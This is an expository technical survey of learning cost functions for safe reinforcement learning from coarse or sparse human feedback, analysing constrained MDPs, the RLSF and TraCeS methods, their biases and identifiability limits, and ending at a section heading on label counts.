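# Learning cost functions from coarse or sparse human feedback

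## What a cost function is, and what makes a label coarse or sparse

Reinforcement learning trains software to act by trial and error. The program, called an agent, acts in a simulator or in the world, receives a number after each move, and adjusts its behaviour to increase the total. If the numbers measure only success at the task, the agent can learn to succeed in harmful ways. For example, a simulated car can reach its destination sooner by cutting in on other cars. One remedy is to add a second number that penalises harm, and the function that produces this number is called the cost function. For many kinds of harm, nobody knows how to write that function down, but a program can learn it from people who watch the agent and judge what it did. Judging every move takes far too long, so researchers have looked for ways to learn the cost function from fewer or vaguer judgements.

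### Reward, cost and the limit on cost

A self-driving car's state (*s*) at a given moment is everything its program takes into account, such as the car's position and speed, the road and the other vehicles. An action (*a*) is what the car does next, such as braking or steering left. A step is a state and the action taken in it. The policy (*π*) gives the probability of each action in each state. When the car follows its policy from the start of a drive to the end, it produces a trajectory (*τ*), the sequence of states and actions. A reward function *r*(*s*, *a*) scores each step for progress at the task, and a cost function *c*(*s*, *a*) scores it for unsafe or unwanted behaviour. In the simplest case, the cost is 1 for an unsafe step and 0 for a safe one.

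The standard way to put the two together is the constrained Markov decision process (CMDP). An ordinary Markov decision process consists of the states, the actions, the reward and the probabilities of passing from one state to the next. The constrained version adds a cost and a limit *b*, and the agent's problem becomes

$$\max_{\pi}\; \mathbb{E}_{\tau\sim\pi}\Big[\sum_{t}\gamma^{t} r(s_t,a_t)\Big] \quad\text{subject to}\quad \mathbb{E}_{\tau\sim\pi}\Big[\sum_{t}\gamma^{t} c(s_t,a_t)\Big]\le b .$$

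The goal is to collect as much reward as possible on average while keeping the average total cost at or below *b*. The discount factor *γ*, between 0 and 1, gives later steps less weight, except at *γ* = 1, where all steps count the same.

The limit applies to an average, so a policy that is harmless on most drives and very harmful on a few can still satisfy it. In *Benchmarking Safe Exploration in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Ray, Achiam and Amodei mention stricter alternatives, including a cap on the probability that the total cost gets too high and a separate limit for every state. In *A Survey of Constraint Formulations in Safe Reinforcement Learning*, Wachi, Shen and Sui (2024) call the constrained approach prevalent but complain that researchers have hardly explored how its many versions relate to one another. Averaging matters for labels because a person who watches one drive judges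 only that drive.

Subtracting the cost from the reward requires the designer to choose the size of the penalty before training. OpenAI's *Safety Gym* (2019), a suite of simulated robot tasks, came with an example in which a car earns money for each trip and pays a fine for each collision. With invented numbers, if a trip pays 10, a careful car that completes 8 trips a day without a collision earns 80. A reckless car that completes 12 trips a day and averages half a collision earns 120 minus half the fine. Reckless driving is therefore the better policy if the fine is below 80, but the designer can't know that threshold before training because it depends on how much time reckless driving saves. In a CMDP, the designer instead chooses an acceptable collision rate, and the training procedure raises the fine until the car meets it.

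More generally, Ray and colleagues say that no formula turns a safety requirement into the right size of penalty. An agent learns unsafe behaviour if the penalty is too small and may learn nothing if it is too severe. *HASARD* (2025), a benchmark for agents that see through a camera, multiplied the cost by 0.1, 0.5, 1 or 2 before subtracting it from the reward, and the resulting agents varied widely in how they traded reward against cost. According to *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026), an introduction to the field, even a well-chosen penalty can fail if the agent's estimates of future reward extrapolate poorly.

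Ray and colleagues offer a second argument for separating costs from rewards, as a conjecture. A cost for striking a human applies whatever the robot is building, whereas a reward for assembling one product is of little use for assembling another. If that is right, labels collected to learn a cost could serve several tasks.

*ROSARL* (2023) objects to this split because a cost function can be as hard to specify as a reward function, so a designer who needs both has twice the work. It concludes that the effort should go into one better reward. Ray and colleagues had already considered a similar objection, that constraints only move the problem of specifying what people want elsewhere. They replied that any technique for learning a reward from human data can also learn a cost. The reply is fair, but the objection still holds for costs written by hand, and learned costs rely on the labels to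 specify what people want.

### Why costs are hard to write by hand

Some cost functions are easy to program. *CRAX* (2026), a benchmark, assigns a cost when the agent hits an obstacle, exceeds a speed limit, rises above a set height, touches the ground with the wrong limb or leaves a permitted region. Each of these takes a few lines of code in a simulator, where the program can read the position of every object.

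Unsafe driving on a real road is hard to capture in a cost function. *Safety through feedback in Constrained RL* (Chirra, Varakantham and Paruchuri, 2024) gives the examples of aggressive lane changes and risky overtakes. Whether an overtake is risky depends on the gap, the oncoming traffic, how far the driver can see and what the car in front is about to do, so the cost function has to account for everyone in the scene. People also disagree about how much risk is too much. A function that covers all this may take a lot of computation to evaluate at every step of a detailed simulation.

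*TraCeS* (Low, Gong and Kumar, 2026) gives a driving example in which the obvious rule, penalizing a car for time spent outside its lane, is wrong. A car that meets a pothole or an animal may have to leave its lane briefly, but the same swerve is unacceptable at high speed on a clear road. So neither the penalty per second nor the total penalty allowed can be a fixed number. A passenger could still give a verdict on the drive without stating any rule.

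Published work on driving shows how often plausible rules reward or penalise the wrong thing. In *Reward (Mis)design for Autonomous Driving*, Knox, Allievi and colleagues (2021) reviewed 19 publications on training driving agents. They judged that 13 used rewards based on rules of thumb about how to drive, such as staying near the centre of the lane, always steering straight and not changing lanes, instead of the outcomes that make a drive good. They note that a penalty on lane changes discourages a car from moving away from a pedestrian who is behaving unpredictably. Another reward, for passing other vehicles, could encourage the risky overtaking that Chirra and colleagues want to penalise. Knox and colleagues examined reward functions, but they state that their checks apply equally to costs.

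### Incomplete, inexact and inaccurate labels

A label is a judgement attached to a piece of data. Ideally, every item a model must learn to score has its own correct label. Training with anything less is called weak supervision. Zhou's 2018 review, *A Brief Introduction to Weakly Supervised Learning*, describes three types. Supervision is incomplete when people have labelled only part of the data, usually a small part. It is inexact when one label covers more than the thing the model has to predict, as when an annotator writes "dog" under a photograph without marking where the dog is. It is inaccurate when some labels are wrong, because the annotator was careless or tired or the picture was hard to classify.

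In the work on agents, "sparse" feedback is mostly incomplete supervision, and "coarse" feedback is inexact supervision. Zhou notes that the types of weak supervision often occur together, and with agents they nearly always would. For example, if a reviewer watches 100 of 1,000 drives, gives each a single verdict and misjudges five, the labels are incomplete, inexact and inaccurate.

When labels are incomplete, active learning lets the program choose which items a person should label next. Semi-supervised learning instead uses structure in the unlabelled items, assuming that similar items should receive similar scores, though Zhou warns that unlabelled data sometimes makes a model worse. For inaccurate labels, most of the theory in the review assumes that errors are random. This is optimistic for safety, because a reviewer whose camera angle hides cyclists behind parked vans will make the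 same mistake on every drive.

The best-known early proposal to train agents this way for safety is in *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (2016), which credits an earlier informal essay by one of its authors. The paper uses the example of a robot that cleans an office. The robot's real objective is something like how happy the user would be after inspecting the result for a few hours, but nobody can spend that long on each training run. The paper therefore proposes semi-supervised reinforcement learning, in which the agent sees its reward on only a small fraction of steps or episodes but has to perform well on all of them. The visible episodes may be a random sample, or the agent may request the ones it would learn most from. The baseline is to discard the unlabelled episodes and train on the rest, which will usually be very slow. A good method should train almost as fast as if every episode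 were labelled. One suggested first experiment was to balance a pole on a cart with the reward shown on a random 10% of episodes.

The same paper also raised coarse labels, which it called distant supervision. Instead of judging a few decisions exactly, a person might give information about an agent's decisions in the aggregate, or noisy hints about the right evaluations. By December of that year, *Generalizing Skills with Semi-Supervised Reinforcement Learning* (2016) had formalised a version of the problem in which the reward is available in some environments and missing in others. Konyushkova, Żołna and colleagues later learned a reward from a limited number of labelled steps plus unlabelled recordings of a simulated robot arm, in *Semi-supervised reward learning for offline reinforcement learning* (2020). Their agents performed nearly as well as agents trained with the true reward, and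 the learned reward did not have to be perfect to be useful.

### The forms a label can take

Two choices define a label: how much behaviour it covers, and what kind of answer the labeller gives.

The smallest unit a label can cover is a single step. A segment is a contiguous stretch of steps, such as steps 200 to 219. A prefix is a stretch that starts at the beginning of the trajectory, so a prefix label at step 40 covers everything up to that step. The largest unit is the whole trajectory. Chirra and colleagues treat segment length as a parameter that the experimenter sets. Shorter segments make it easier to find the step at fault but require more labelling.

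Binary feedback labels a stretch safe or unsafe. Sum feedback gives the stretch's total cost as a number. A comparison names the better of two stretches, as in training on human preferences between short clips. In principle, the sum carries the most information, since "17 unsafe steps" rules out far more than "unsafe" does. Chirra and colleagues nevertheless prefer binary answers for human labellers, arguing that people find them more intuitive and give numbers less consistently. Comparisons have a drawback specific to safety. Knowing that drive A was safer than drive B does not establish whether either was acceptable, and a CMDP requires that information.

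### Any unsafe step, or too many of them

A label on a long segment is useful only if you know the rule that connects the label to the segment's individual steps. The literature mainly uses two such rules.

Multiple instance learning (MIL) is machine learning from labels on groups. Zhou illustrates it with drug discovery. A molecule can take many shapes, and it works as a drug if one of them is right. Chemists know which molecules work, but not which shape is responsible. In MIL, each group (or "bag") is a set of instances, *X* = {*x*₁, …, *x*ₘ}, and the standard assumption is that a group is positive if at least one of its instances is positive. When learning costs, the group is a trajectory, the instances are its steps, and "positive" means unsafe. Chirra and colleagues give their labellers the same rule: mark a segment unsafe if the agent enters an unsafe state at any point in it. They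 chose this rule because labellers would be less consistent if asked to count unsafe states or use their own discretion.

MIL is an imperfect fit for learning cost functions. Zhou notes that its original purpose was to predict the labels of new groups, and that only some studies also try to find the instance responsible for a label. Finding that instance is the main goal when learning a cost function. A model might classify drives as safe or unsafe fairly well by detecting fog, but that would not help teach the car which manoeuvre to avoid.

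The alternative is a threshold rule. In the account that Low and colleagues give, undesirable behaviour accumulates, and a trajectory is acceptable as long as the total stays within a tolerance:

$$\text{accept } \tau \iff \sum_{t} c(s_t,a_t)\le b .$$

Because costs are never negative, a trajectory whose total cost exceeds the limit stays over it. In the benchmark tasks, some of which run for 1,000 steps, each unsafe step costs 1 and the limit is 25. Zhou mentions variants of multiple-instance learning (MIL) in which no single instance is decisive and every instance contributes to the label. The threshold rule is of this kind.

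With *b* = 0 the two rules are the same. When *b* is above zero, they differ most in what a "safe" label implies. Under the MIL rule, it means that every step in the trajectory is safe, but under a threshold of 25, a trajectory labeled safe may contain up to 25 unsafe steps, so the label doesn't establish that any particular step is safe. A method built for the MIL rule but given threshold labels would therefore treat some unsafe steps as safe.

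### A million labels or a thousand

Suppose an agent trains for 1,000 episodes of 1,000 steps each, which is a small run for this field. The table shows how many labels it takes to cover the whole run at three levels of detail, and how many patterns of safe and unsafe steps fit a single "unsafe" label under the MIL rule.

| One label covers | Labels needed | Patterns that fit one "unsafe" label |
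|---|---|---|
| a step | 1,000,000 | 1 |
| a segment of 20 steps | 50,000 | 1,048,575 |
| a whole trajectory | 1,000 | about 10³⁰¹ |

Labelling whole trajectories cuts the number of labels by a factor of a thousand, and labelling only one episode in ten would cut it by another factor of ten. Coarse labels save less human time than the factor of a thousand suggests, because someone who gives one verdict on a drive still has to watch it. Sparse labels do reduce viewing time, because no one has to watch the unlabelled episodes.

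The last column shows what information is lost. Under the MIL rule, a "safe" label on a trajectory means that all 1,000 steps are safe. An "unsafe" label means only that at least one step is unsafe, so the fault could be one late brake at step 612 or tailgating from start to finish. Working out which steps were responsible is called credit assignment, and Knox and colleagues observe that it gets hard on drives of minutes or hours, where much of what matters becomes clear only at the end.

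Prefix labels narrow down when a trajectory became unacceptable. As Low and colleagues point out, a trajectory that was acceptable at step 20 but not at step 40 became unacceptable somewhere from step 21 to step 40. Under a threshold rule, though, even knowing the exact step would not identify which steps were harmful. If the limit is 25 unsafe steps, the 26th exceeds it but may be no worse than the previous 25. The harmful steps in a rejected trajectory can be distinguished from the harmless ones only by comparing it with other trajectories that contain some of the same steps but received a different label.

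## Theory of turning a verdict on a whole trajectory into a cost for each step

Nobody can make these comparisons by eye across thousands of labelled trajectories, so researchers write a formula for the probability of each label and use it to fit the step costs. Reinforcement Learning from Safety Feedback (RLSF), the method of Chirra and colleagues, gives each step a cost of 0 or 1 and assumes the limit on total cost is known. TraCeS, the method of Low and colleagues, works without knowing the limit. Both methods start from a product of per-step probabilities but modify it differently, which leads to different errors in the learned costs.

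### The probability of a label

Let *p*(*s*, *a*) be a model's estimate of the probability that a step is safe. Under the MIL rule a segment is safe only if all its steps are, so the estimated probability that a segment running from step *i* to step *j* is safe is

$$P(\text{safe}) = \prod_{t=i}^{j} p(s_t,a_t).$$

The textbook way to fit such a model is maximum likelihood, which picks the estimates that make the observed labels most probable. With *y* = 1 for a segment labelled safe and *y* = 0 for one labelled unsafe, training minimises the loss

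$$L = -\,\mathbb{E}\Big[\,y\sum_{t}\log p(s_t,a_t) + (1-y)\log\Big(1-\prod_{t}p(s_t,a_t)\Big)\Big].$$

In principle this is the right objective. The true cost function predicts every label with certainty, so its loss is zero.

Multiplying the per-step probabilities causes numerical problems in long segments. An untrained network that rates every step 50% safe gives a 500-step segment a probability of about 3 × 10⁻¹⁵¹ of being safe, which ordinary 32-bit arithmetic rounds to zero. The product is only 0.7% when every step is rated 99% safe, but 61% when every step is rated 99.9% safe. It is almost flat for most per-step probabilities and climbs steeply only near 1. When Chirra and colleagues tried a few training steps on this loss with whole-trajectory labels, the gradients (which set the size and direction of each adjustment) started out large and then quickly vanished or exploded.

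### Giving every step its segment's label

RLSF gets round this by replacing one term. In place of 1 − ∏*p*, the probability that at least one step is unsafe, it uses ∏(1 − *p*), the probability that every step is unsafe. The logarithm of the new product splits into a sum, and the loss becomes

$$L^{\text{sur}} = -\,\mathbb{E}\sum_{t}\Big[\,y\log p(s_t,a_t) + (1-y)\log\big(1-p(s_t,a_t)\big)\Big].$$

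This is the ordinary loss for classifying single steps, with each step given the label of its segment. A 500-step drive with one unsafe step, such as a bad overtake, gives 500 training examples labelled unsafe, and 499 of those labels are wrong. The only possible error is a safe step labelled unsafe, because a segment that contains an unsafe step is always labelled unsafe.

Chirra and colleagues prove that the surrogate loss is never smaller than the likelihood loss, so minimising the surrogate lowers an upper bound on the likelihood loss. The inequality holds because "every step is unsafe" is a special case of "at least one step is unsafe", so it can't be more probable. But the bound can be very loose. For the untrained network above and a 500-step segment labelled unsafe, the likelihood loss is practically zero and the surrogate loss is 347. The true cost function has an infinite surrogate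 loss if an unsafe segment contains even one safe step, because it assigns zero probability to the unsafe label that step inherited. The function that minimises the surrogate is therefore not the true cost function, and it has to be derived separately.

Let *d*_g(*s*, *a*) be the frequency with which a step occurs in segments labelled safe, and *d*_b(*s*, *a*) the frequency with which it occurs in segments labelled unsafe. The step contributes −[*d*_g log *p* + *d*_b log(1 − *p*)] to the loss. Setting the derivative to zero gives *d*_g/*p* = *d*_b/(1 − *p*), and hence

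$$p^{*}(s,a)=\frac{d_g(s,a)}{d_g(s,a)+d_b(s,a)} .$$

The best estimate, *p*\*, is the share of the step's labelled occurrences that fell in safe segments. A manoeuvre that occurs 40 times, 30 of them in safe segments, has a *p*\* of 0.75. RLSF then sets the learned cost *c*\* to 1 if *p*\* is below ½, meaning that most of the step's labelled occurrences fell in unsafe segments, and to 0 otherwise.

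### Why the learned cost errs upwards

Consider an unsafe step. Every segment that contains it is unsafe, so *d*_g = 0, *p*\* = 0 and the learned cost is 1, which is correct. A safe step has a true cost of 0, and its learned cost is either 0 or 1. So the learned cost is at least as high as the true cost on every step. Summing over the steps that a policy *π* visits gives

$$\mathbb{E}_\pi\Big[\sum_t\gamma^t c^{*}(s_t,a_t)\Big]-\mathbb{E}_\pi\Big[\sum_t\gamma^t c(s_t,a_t)\Big]=\mathbb{E}_\pi\Big[\sum_t\gamma^t\,\mathbb{1}\{c(s_t,a_t)=0,\; d_b>d_g\}\Big]\ge 0 .$$

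The right-hand side counts the safe steps that the policy visits and that occur more often in unsafe segments than in safe ones. This is the overestimation bias, and it also yields the method's safety guarantee that a policy which keeps the learned cost within the limit keeps the true cost within it too.

An invented example shows how large the bias can get. Suppose each step is unsafe with probability *q*, independently of all the others. A safe step in a segment of length *k* has *k* − 1 neighbours, and the segment is safe only if all of them are, so for a safe step

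$$p^{*}=(1-q)^{k-1}.$$

| Share of steps that are unsafe (*q*) | Longest segment before RLSF marks safe steps unsafe | *p*\* of a safe step, 20-step segments | *p*\* of a safe step, 500-step segments |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 693 steps | 0.98 | 0.61 |
| 1% | 69 steps | 0.83 | 0.007 |
| 10% | 7 steps | 0.14 | about 10⁻²³ |
| 50% | 2 steps | 0.000002 | about 10⁻¹⁵⁰ |

Beyond the length in the second column, the learned cost is 1 for every step, so the agent can't learn from it what to avoid. The lower rows matter most at the start of training, when an agent acts more or less at random and much of what it does is unsafe. In their driving simulator, Chirra and colleagues found that an evaluator would have had to mark every long segment from an untrained policy unsafe, so they used a verdict for each step instead.

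The example is pessimistic because it assumes that violations are independent, when they tend to come in runs. A robot that crosses a boundary usually stays outside for a while. If the 1% of steps that are unsafe all fell in 5% of the episodes, 96% of safe steps would belong to safe episodes, however long the episodes were. That may be why RLSF can work with only one label per episode of 500 or 1,000 steps in some simulated tasks. Even then, some safe steps get a cost of 1. For example, if a fast approach to a junction ends in a collision more often than not, it gets a cost of 1 even when the driver brakes in time. Some users might welcome that as a safety margin, although nothing in the labels specifies one.

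Chirra and colleagues argue that the misclassification is likely to shrink with more data or shorter segments. The formula supports the claim about shorter segments but not the one about more data, because it doesn't include the number of labelled segments. Doubling the number of drives from the same policy would only make the estimate of *p*\* more precise. New drives reduce the bias if they come from a safer policy, because the safe steps then appear in more safe segments.

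Much of the bias comes from the cut at ½, not from the copied labels. With *q* = 10% and 20-step segments, safe steps score 0.14 and unsafe steps score exactly 0, so a cut at 0.05 would separate them perfectly given enough data. The idea has a precedent in multiple instance learning. According to *Learning Neural Networks with Two Nonlinear Layers in Polynomial Time* (2017), Blum and Kalai showed in 1998 that learning from group labels reduces to learning from single items whose labels err in only one direction. Their proof assumes that the items in a group are drawn independently from one distribution, so every safe item has the same chance of a wrong label. Trajectories break this assumption because a car's position at one moment nearly determines its position at the next. Sabato and Tishby dropped the assumption in *Multi-Instance Learning with Any Hypothesis Class* (2011), but their bounds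 cover the labels of new groups, not single items.

The bias can also sustain itself, because the agent avoids regions where the learned cost is too high and never collects the labels that would correct it. If the cost is too low, the agent enters the region and the next round of labels reveals the mistake. Chirra and colleagues suggest that this loop, together with forgetting, may explain why their agents became too cautious when the program kept only the latest 100,000 steps of feedback, about two rounds' worth. They also try loosening the limit by a constant to offset the bias, though nobody knows the right constant in advance.

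### When the safety guarantee holds

The guarantee assumes that every step occurs in the labelled data, since otherwise *p*\* is zero divided by zero. The simulated robots have continuous positions and speeds, so the same step almost never occurs twice, and the network has to extrapolate from similar steps. An unsafe step just outside a boundary may resemble thousands of safe steps just inside it, and the network may therefore estimate *p*\* above ½. The learned cost of that step is then 0, and the inequality fails near the boundary, where it matters most.

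The proof also requires *d*_g = 0 for every unsafe step, which means that labellers never miss a violation. In practice, the method tolerates some random misses. If reviewers overlook a violation at random 20% of the time, the unsafe step scores at most about 0.2, which is below the cut at ½, so it still gets a cost of 1. A cut at 0.05 would remove much of the overestimation, but it would start giving unsafe steps a cost of 0 once reviewers missed more than 5% of violations. Systematic misses are worse. The reviewer from the earlier example, whose camera angle hides cyclists behind parked vans, will label most of those near-collisions safe, so their learned cost will be 0 however many drives he watches.

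Labels given under a threshold rule cause the same failure, because an unsafe step can then occur mostly in accepted trajectories. Low and colleagues used such labels when they compared RLSF with TraCeS, so the guarantee didn't cover their RLSF runs.

The third assumption is that training reaches the exact optimum. A real network trained on finite data will fall short of it, overestimating the cost of some steps and underestimating the cost of others. The agent is trained to get high reward at low learned cost, so it drifts towards high-reward steps that the network has wrongly classified as safe. New labels can correct these errors, but only after the agent has taken those steps.

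Even under all three assumptions, the guarantee only rules out costs that are too low. A function that assigned a cost of 1 to every step would also satisfy it, but would make every policy unacceptable under any cost limit below the number of steps in the episode.

*Certified Safety Curation* (2026) bases its guarantee on random sampling. The method draws trajectories uniformly, without replacement, from a fixed dataset and obtains a safe-or-unsafe label for each. The random draw makes its statistical test exact for a finite dataset, even when the step costs are unknown. The labels must still be correct, and in the experiments they came from the benchmark's own cost function. A count of unsafe trajectories also doesn't identify which steps made them unsafe, so the problem of assigning step costs for training an agent remains.

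### TraCeS and the chance of still being acceptable

TraCeS (Trajectory-based Constraint Estimation for Safety) keeps the product but changes what the factors mean. Let *S*_t be the estimated probability that a trajectory is still acceptable after step *t*, and start from certainty, *S*₋₁ = 1. Each step gets the factor by which it changed that probability:

$$P_t=\frac{S_t}{S_{t-1}},\qquad \prod_{t=0}^{T-1}P_t=\frac{S_0}{1}\cdot\frac{S_1}{S_0}\cdots\frac{S_{T-1}}{S_{T-2}}=S_{T-1}.$$

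When the factors are multiplied, everything cancels except the last term, which is the estimate for the whole trajectory. For example, if the estimate runs 0.98, 0.98, 0.49, 0.49, the factors are 0.98, 1, 0.5 and 1, so most of the blame goes to the third step.

The method assumes that a violation is irreversible, so the estimate can never rise and each factor lies between 0 and 1. Low and colleagues list entering a forbidden region, crashing and exceeding a cumulative budget as irreversible violations. Breaking a rule that a car's average speed must stay below 50 would be reversible, because the driver can slow down and bring the average back below 50.

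In RLSF, the probability for a step depends only on that step, whereas a TraCeS factor also depends on everything that came before. This is because the TraCeS model is a recurrent network, which carries a running summary of the sequence. If the limit is 25 unsafe steps, a perfect estimator would give the first 25 a factor of 1 and the 26th a factor of 0, although all 26 did equal harm. So the factor measures how far a step moved the trajectory towards rejection, which differs from the cost *c*(*s*, *a*). Because the same action can get a different factor early and late in an episode, Low and colleagues also feed the running summary to the policy and to the network that predicts future cost.

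Training uses cross-entropy, the standard loss for yes-or-no predictions. With *ψ* = 1 for an accepted trajectory and *ψ* = 0 for a rejected one, it is

$$L=-\,\mathbb{E}\Big[\psi\sum_t\log P_t+(1-\psi)\log\Big(1-e^{\sum_t\log P_t}\Big)\Big].$$

Apart from the dependence on history, this is the likelihood that Chirra and colleagues abandoned as unstable. TraCeS makes it workable in part by having the network output log *P*_t directly, which turns a long product into a sum, and by setting a minimum of −7 for each logarithm. The prefix labels also help. The main experiments use one every 20 steps on the tasks of 500 and 1,000 steps, so the shortest products have 20 factors.

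TraCeS keeps the likelihood, so it trains with cross-entropy. This is a proper scoring rule, meaning that the true probabilities minimise its expected value. With unlimited data and a flexible enough network, TraCeS would therefore learn the right probability of acceptance, without RLSF's built-in upward bias. It becomes conservative at the next stage, when it turns the probabilities into a constraint.

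### The Jensen gap

Since TraCeS doesn't know the true limit on cost, it requires instead that at least a share *d* of trajectories be acceptable, normally 90%. In terms of the factors, the requirement is E[∏*P*_t] ≥ *d*. Standard CMDP algorithms can't use this, because they need a total that adds up step by step. Taking logarithms helps only halfway, since the logarithm sits outside the average. Jensen's inequality gets it inside. The logarithm of an average is never smaller than the average of the logarithms, so

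$$\log\mathbb{E}\Big[\prod_t P_t\Big]\;\ge\;\mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_t\log P_t\Big].$$

If the right-hand side is at least log *d*, the left-hand side is too. TraCeS imposes the condition on the right. Defining a surrogate cost of −log *P*_t for each step and a surrogate budget of −log *d* turns it into

$$\mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_t \big(-\log P_t\big)\Big]\le -\log d ,$$

which has the form of an ordinary CMDP. A step with a factor of 1 costs nothing, a step with a factor of ½ costs 0.69, and *d* = 0.9 sets a budget of 0.105.

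The new condition is stricter than the one it replaces. Suppose the estimator gives 95% of a policy's trajectories a score of 1 and the other 5% a score of 0.01. The average score is about 0.95, which is above 0.9, so the policy meets the original requirement. But its surrogate cost is 5% of −log 0.01, or 0.05 × 4.61 = 0.23, which is more than twice the budget, so it fails the new condition.

The budget becomes stricter as the estimator scores bad trajectories closer to zero. If the remaining trajectories all score 1, the budget for *d* = 0.9 allows 4.6% of trajectories to score 0.1, 2.3% to score 0.01, or 1.5% to have a single step at the floor of −7. A setting that nominally tolerates one bad trajectory in ten may therefore tolerate only one in 66. Without the floor, a single trajectory scored at exactly zero would make the average cost infinite.

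Low and colleagues prove a bound on the gap between the two sides of the inequality. If no trajectory's score *p̂* falls below *ε*, then

$$\log\mathbb{E}[\hat p]-\mathbb{E}[\log\hat p]\;\le\;\frac{\operatorname{Var}(\hat p)}{2\varepsilon^{2}} .$$

In the example above, the gap is 0.18 and the bound is 233. The bound is useless for long episodes. With a floor of −7 per step, the lowest possible score for a 1,000-step trajectory is *e*⁻⁷⁰⁰⁰, so the bound multiplies the variance by roughly 10⁶⁰⁸⁰. Yet the gap cannot exceed 7,000, because the logarithm of a score lies between −7,000 and 0.

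Low and colleagues acknowledge that the bound loosens as episodes get longer, and present it as a worst-case diagnostic. They correctly add that this doesn't make the constraint too optimistic, since Jensen's inequality holds however wide the gap is. But the bound was supposed to limit how over-cautious the agent becomes, and it is too loose to do that for long episodes. They expect the gap to shrink as training goes on and the scores vary less. That will happen if the policy almost stops producing trajectories that the estimator rejects. But if the estimator's scores just move towards 0 and 1 while the policy stays the same, the gap will widen.

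Label noise can also raise the estimated cost of a faultless trajectory, for reasons unrelated to Jensen's inequality. If one verdict in five is wrong at random, an accurate estimator of the labels gives such a trajectory a score of 0.8, which corresponds to a cost of 0.22, so no policy can meet a budget of 0.105. Low and colleagues attribute their agents' caution under noisy labels to a wider Jensen gap, but this simpler mechanism would also produce caution.

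The other effect is discounting, which works against safety. For tasks without a fixed end, the paper multiplies the surrogate cost at step *t* by *γ*ᵗ, and it lists *γ* = 0.99 among its settings. A violation with a cost of 7 at step 500 then counts for only 0.046. If the budget applies to the discounted sum, a policy could commit such a violation in every episode and stay within budget, as long as the violation came at about step 418 or later. The derivation guarantees acceptable behaviour only for the undiscounted sum, and only according to the estimator's scores, so a trajectory wrongly scored at 1 has zero cost.

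### What no estimator can recover

Suppose a car accelerates hard when, and only when, it is about to cut in on another driver, and reviewers reject every drive with this maneuver. The cause may be the acceleration, the cutting in, or both. Under the MIL rule, all three explanations predict the same verdict on every drive, so more drives of the same kind can't distinguish them. RLSF finds *d*_g = 0 for both steps and, by its own rule, marks both unsafe, though the data don't show that both are.

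Numerical labels don't solve this. If a reviewer reports the exact total cost of each drive, every drive gives one linear equation in the unknown step costs. If two steps, such as hard acceleration and cutting in, occur equally often in every drive, the equations determine only the sum of their costs. If that sum is 1, the costs could be 1 and 0, 0 and 1, or 0.5 each. A single drive with hard acceleration and no cutting in would be enough to separate them.

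Prefix labels can help if one falls between the two steps. When Low and colleagues spaced these labels further apart, safety or reward got worse on some tasks. They suggest that the estimator had fewer before-and-after comparisons within a drive, which made it harder to separate behaviour that merely accompanies violations from behaviour that indicates them.

In *Redistribution-based Cost Inference Improves Sparse Safe Offline RL*, Gelo, Nangue Tasse and colleagues (2026) use this freedom to spread an episode's cost over its steps. A supervisor stops each unsafe episode at the first violation, so the episode has a total cost of 1, all of it on the last step. They train a network to predict the total from each prefix of the episode, and set each step's cost to the resulting change in the prediction. Suppose the predictions for a four-step unsafe episode are 0.1, 0.1, 0.6 and 0.9. The steps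 then have costs of 0.1, 0, 0.5 and 0.3, and adding 0.1 to the last step brings the sum to 1. Because every trajectory keeps its original total, each policy keeps its original average total. The same policies therefore meet the cost limit, and the best policy among them stays the same.

The theorem holds however poor the predictions are, because the correction on the last step removes any error in the sum. It therefore doesn't show that a particular step deserves its cost. A network that always predicted zero would leave the whole cost on the last step and still satisfy the theorem. Gelo and colleagues acknowledge that their costs capture statistical associations and identify risky situations rather than the actions that cause harm. Their equality is also for undiscounted sums and may not hold when later costs are discounted. With a discount factor of 0.99, moving a cost from step 100 to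 the first step raises its weight from 0.37 to 1.

For rewards there is a general theory of this ambiguity. Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2022), in *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*, show that several reward functions often fit the same data even when the data are unlimited. One way to produce such alternatives is potential shaping, an older idea that takes discounting into account. Applied to a cost, it picks any function *Φ* of the state and sets

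$$c'(s,a,s')=c(s,a)+\gamma\,\Phi(s')-\Phi(s),$$

where *s*′ is the next state. Along a trajectory the added terms cancel in pairs, leaving only the values of *Φ* at the start and the end. If *Φ* is zero at both, every trajectory keeps its discounted total while the step costs change almost at will. For instance, *Φ* could rise as a car nears a busy junction and fall again beyond it, so that the car pays on the approach and gets a refund on the far side. RLSF and TraCeS exclude refunds by requiring costs of zero or more. That assumption narrows the choice of step costs, but it can't separate steps that always occur together.

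When the limit is also unknown, even more cost functions fit the same verdicts. Low and colleagues note that adding the same constant to a trajectory's total cost and to the limit leaves the predicted verdict unchanged. In episodes of 1,000 steps, a cost of 1 per unsafe step with a limit of 25 gives the same verdicts as a cost of 1.01 per unsafe step, 0.01 per safe step and a limit of 35. The second version penalises even safe steps, so it can give wrong verdicts when episodes vary in length. A simpler baseline in their paper learns the cost and the limit separately, and they suspect that this ambiguity contributed to its erratic results.

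Skalse and colleagues treat ambiguity as harmless when every function that fits the data leads to the same outcome. That condition may well hold for an agent that stays in the setting where people labelled its behaviour. The car that always accelerates before cutting in will stop doing both, whether the learned cost falls on the acceleration or on the cutting in. But its designers might reuse the learned cost on a motorway slip road, where hard acceleration is the safe way to merge. If the cost falls on the acceleration, the car will merge too slowly into fast traffic.

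## Theory of how many labels a trajectory needs

A learned cost function can lead to good behaviour even if it assigns cost to the wrong step, provided it gets the total cost of each policy roughly right. An agent may therefore need fewer labels to act well than to learn the cost of every step. How many fewer depends on the kind of label. One numerical label per trajectory is nearly as useful as one per step, but with yes-or-no labels, one per trajectory can be worse by a factor that grows exponentially with the trajectory's length. The theorems behind these claims concern rewards, but a cost is a reward with the sign reversed, so the arguments about estimating totals carry over.

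### Regret and the number of episodes

Theorists usually measure how fast an agent learns by its regret, the total reward it loses during learning compared with acting optimally from the start. Over *K* episodes,

$$R(K)=\sum_{k=1}^{K}\big(V^{*}-V^{\pi_k}\big),$$

where *V*\* is the average total reward of the best policy and *V*^π_k that of the policy the agent follows in episode *k*. If the best policy earns 80 per episode and the agent's first three policies earn 50, 65 and 78, its regret after three episodes is 30 + 15 + 2 = 47.

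An agent that never improves has regret proportional to the number of episodes, *K*. Most of the guarantees below have the form *C*√*K*, so the average loss per episode is *C*/√*K*, which shrinks towards zero. Reducing the average loss to *ε* takes (*C*/*ε*)² episodes, so if *C* is 10 times larger, someone has to label 100 times as many episodes.

### One label per segment

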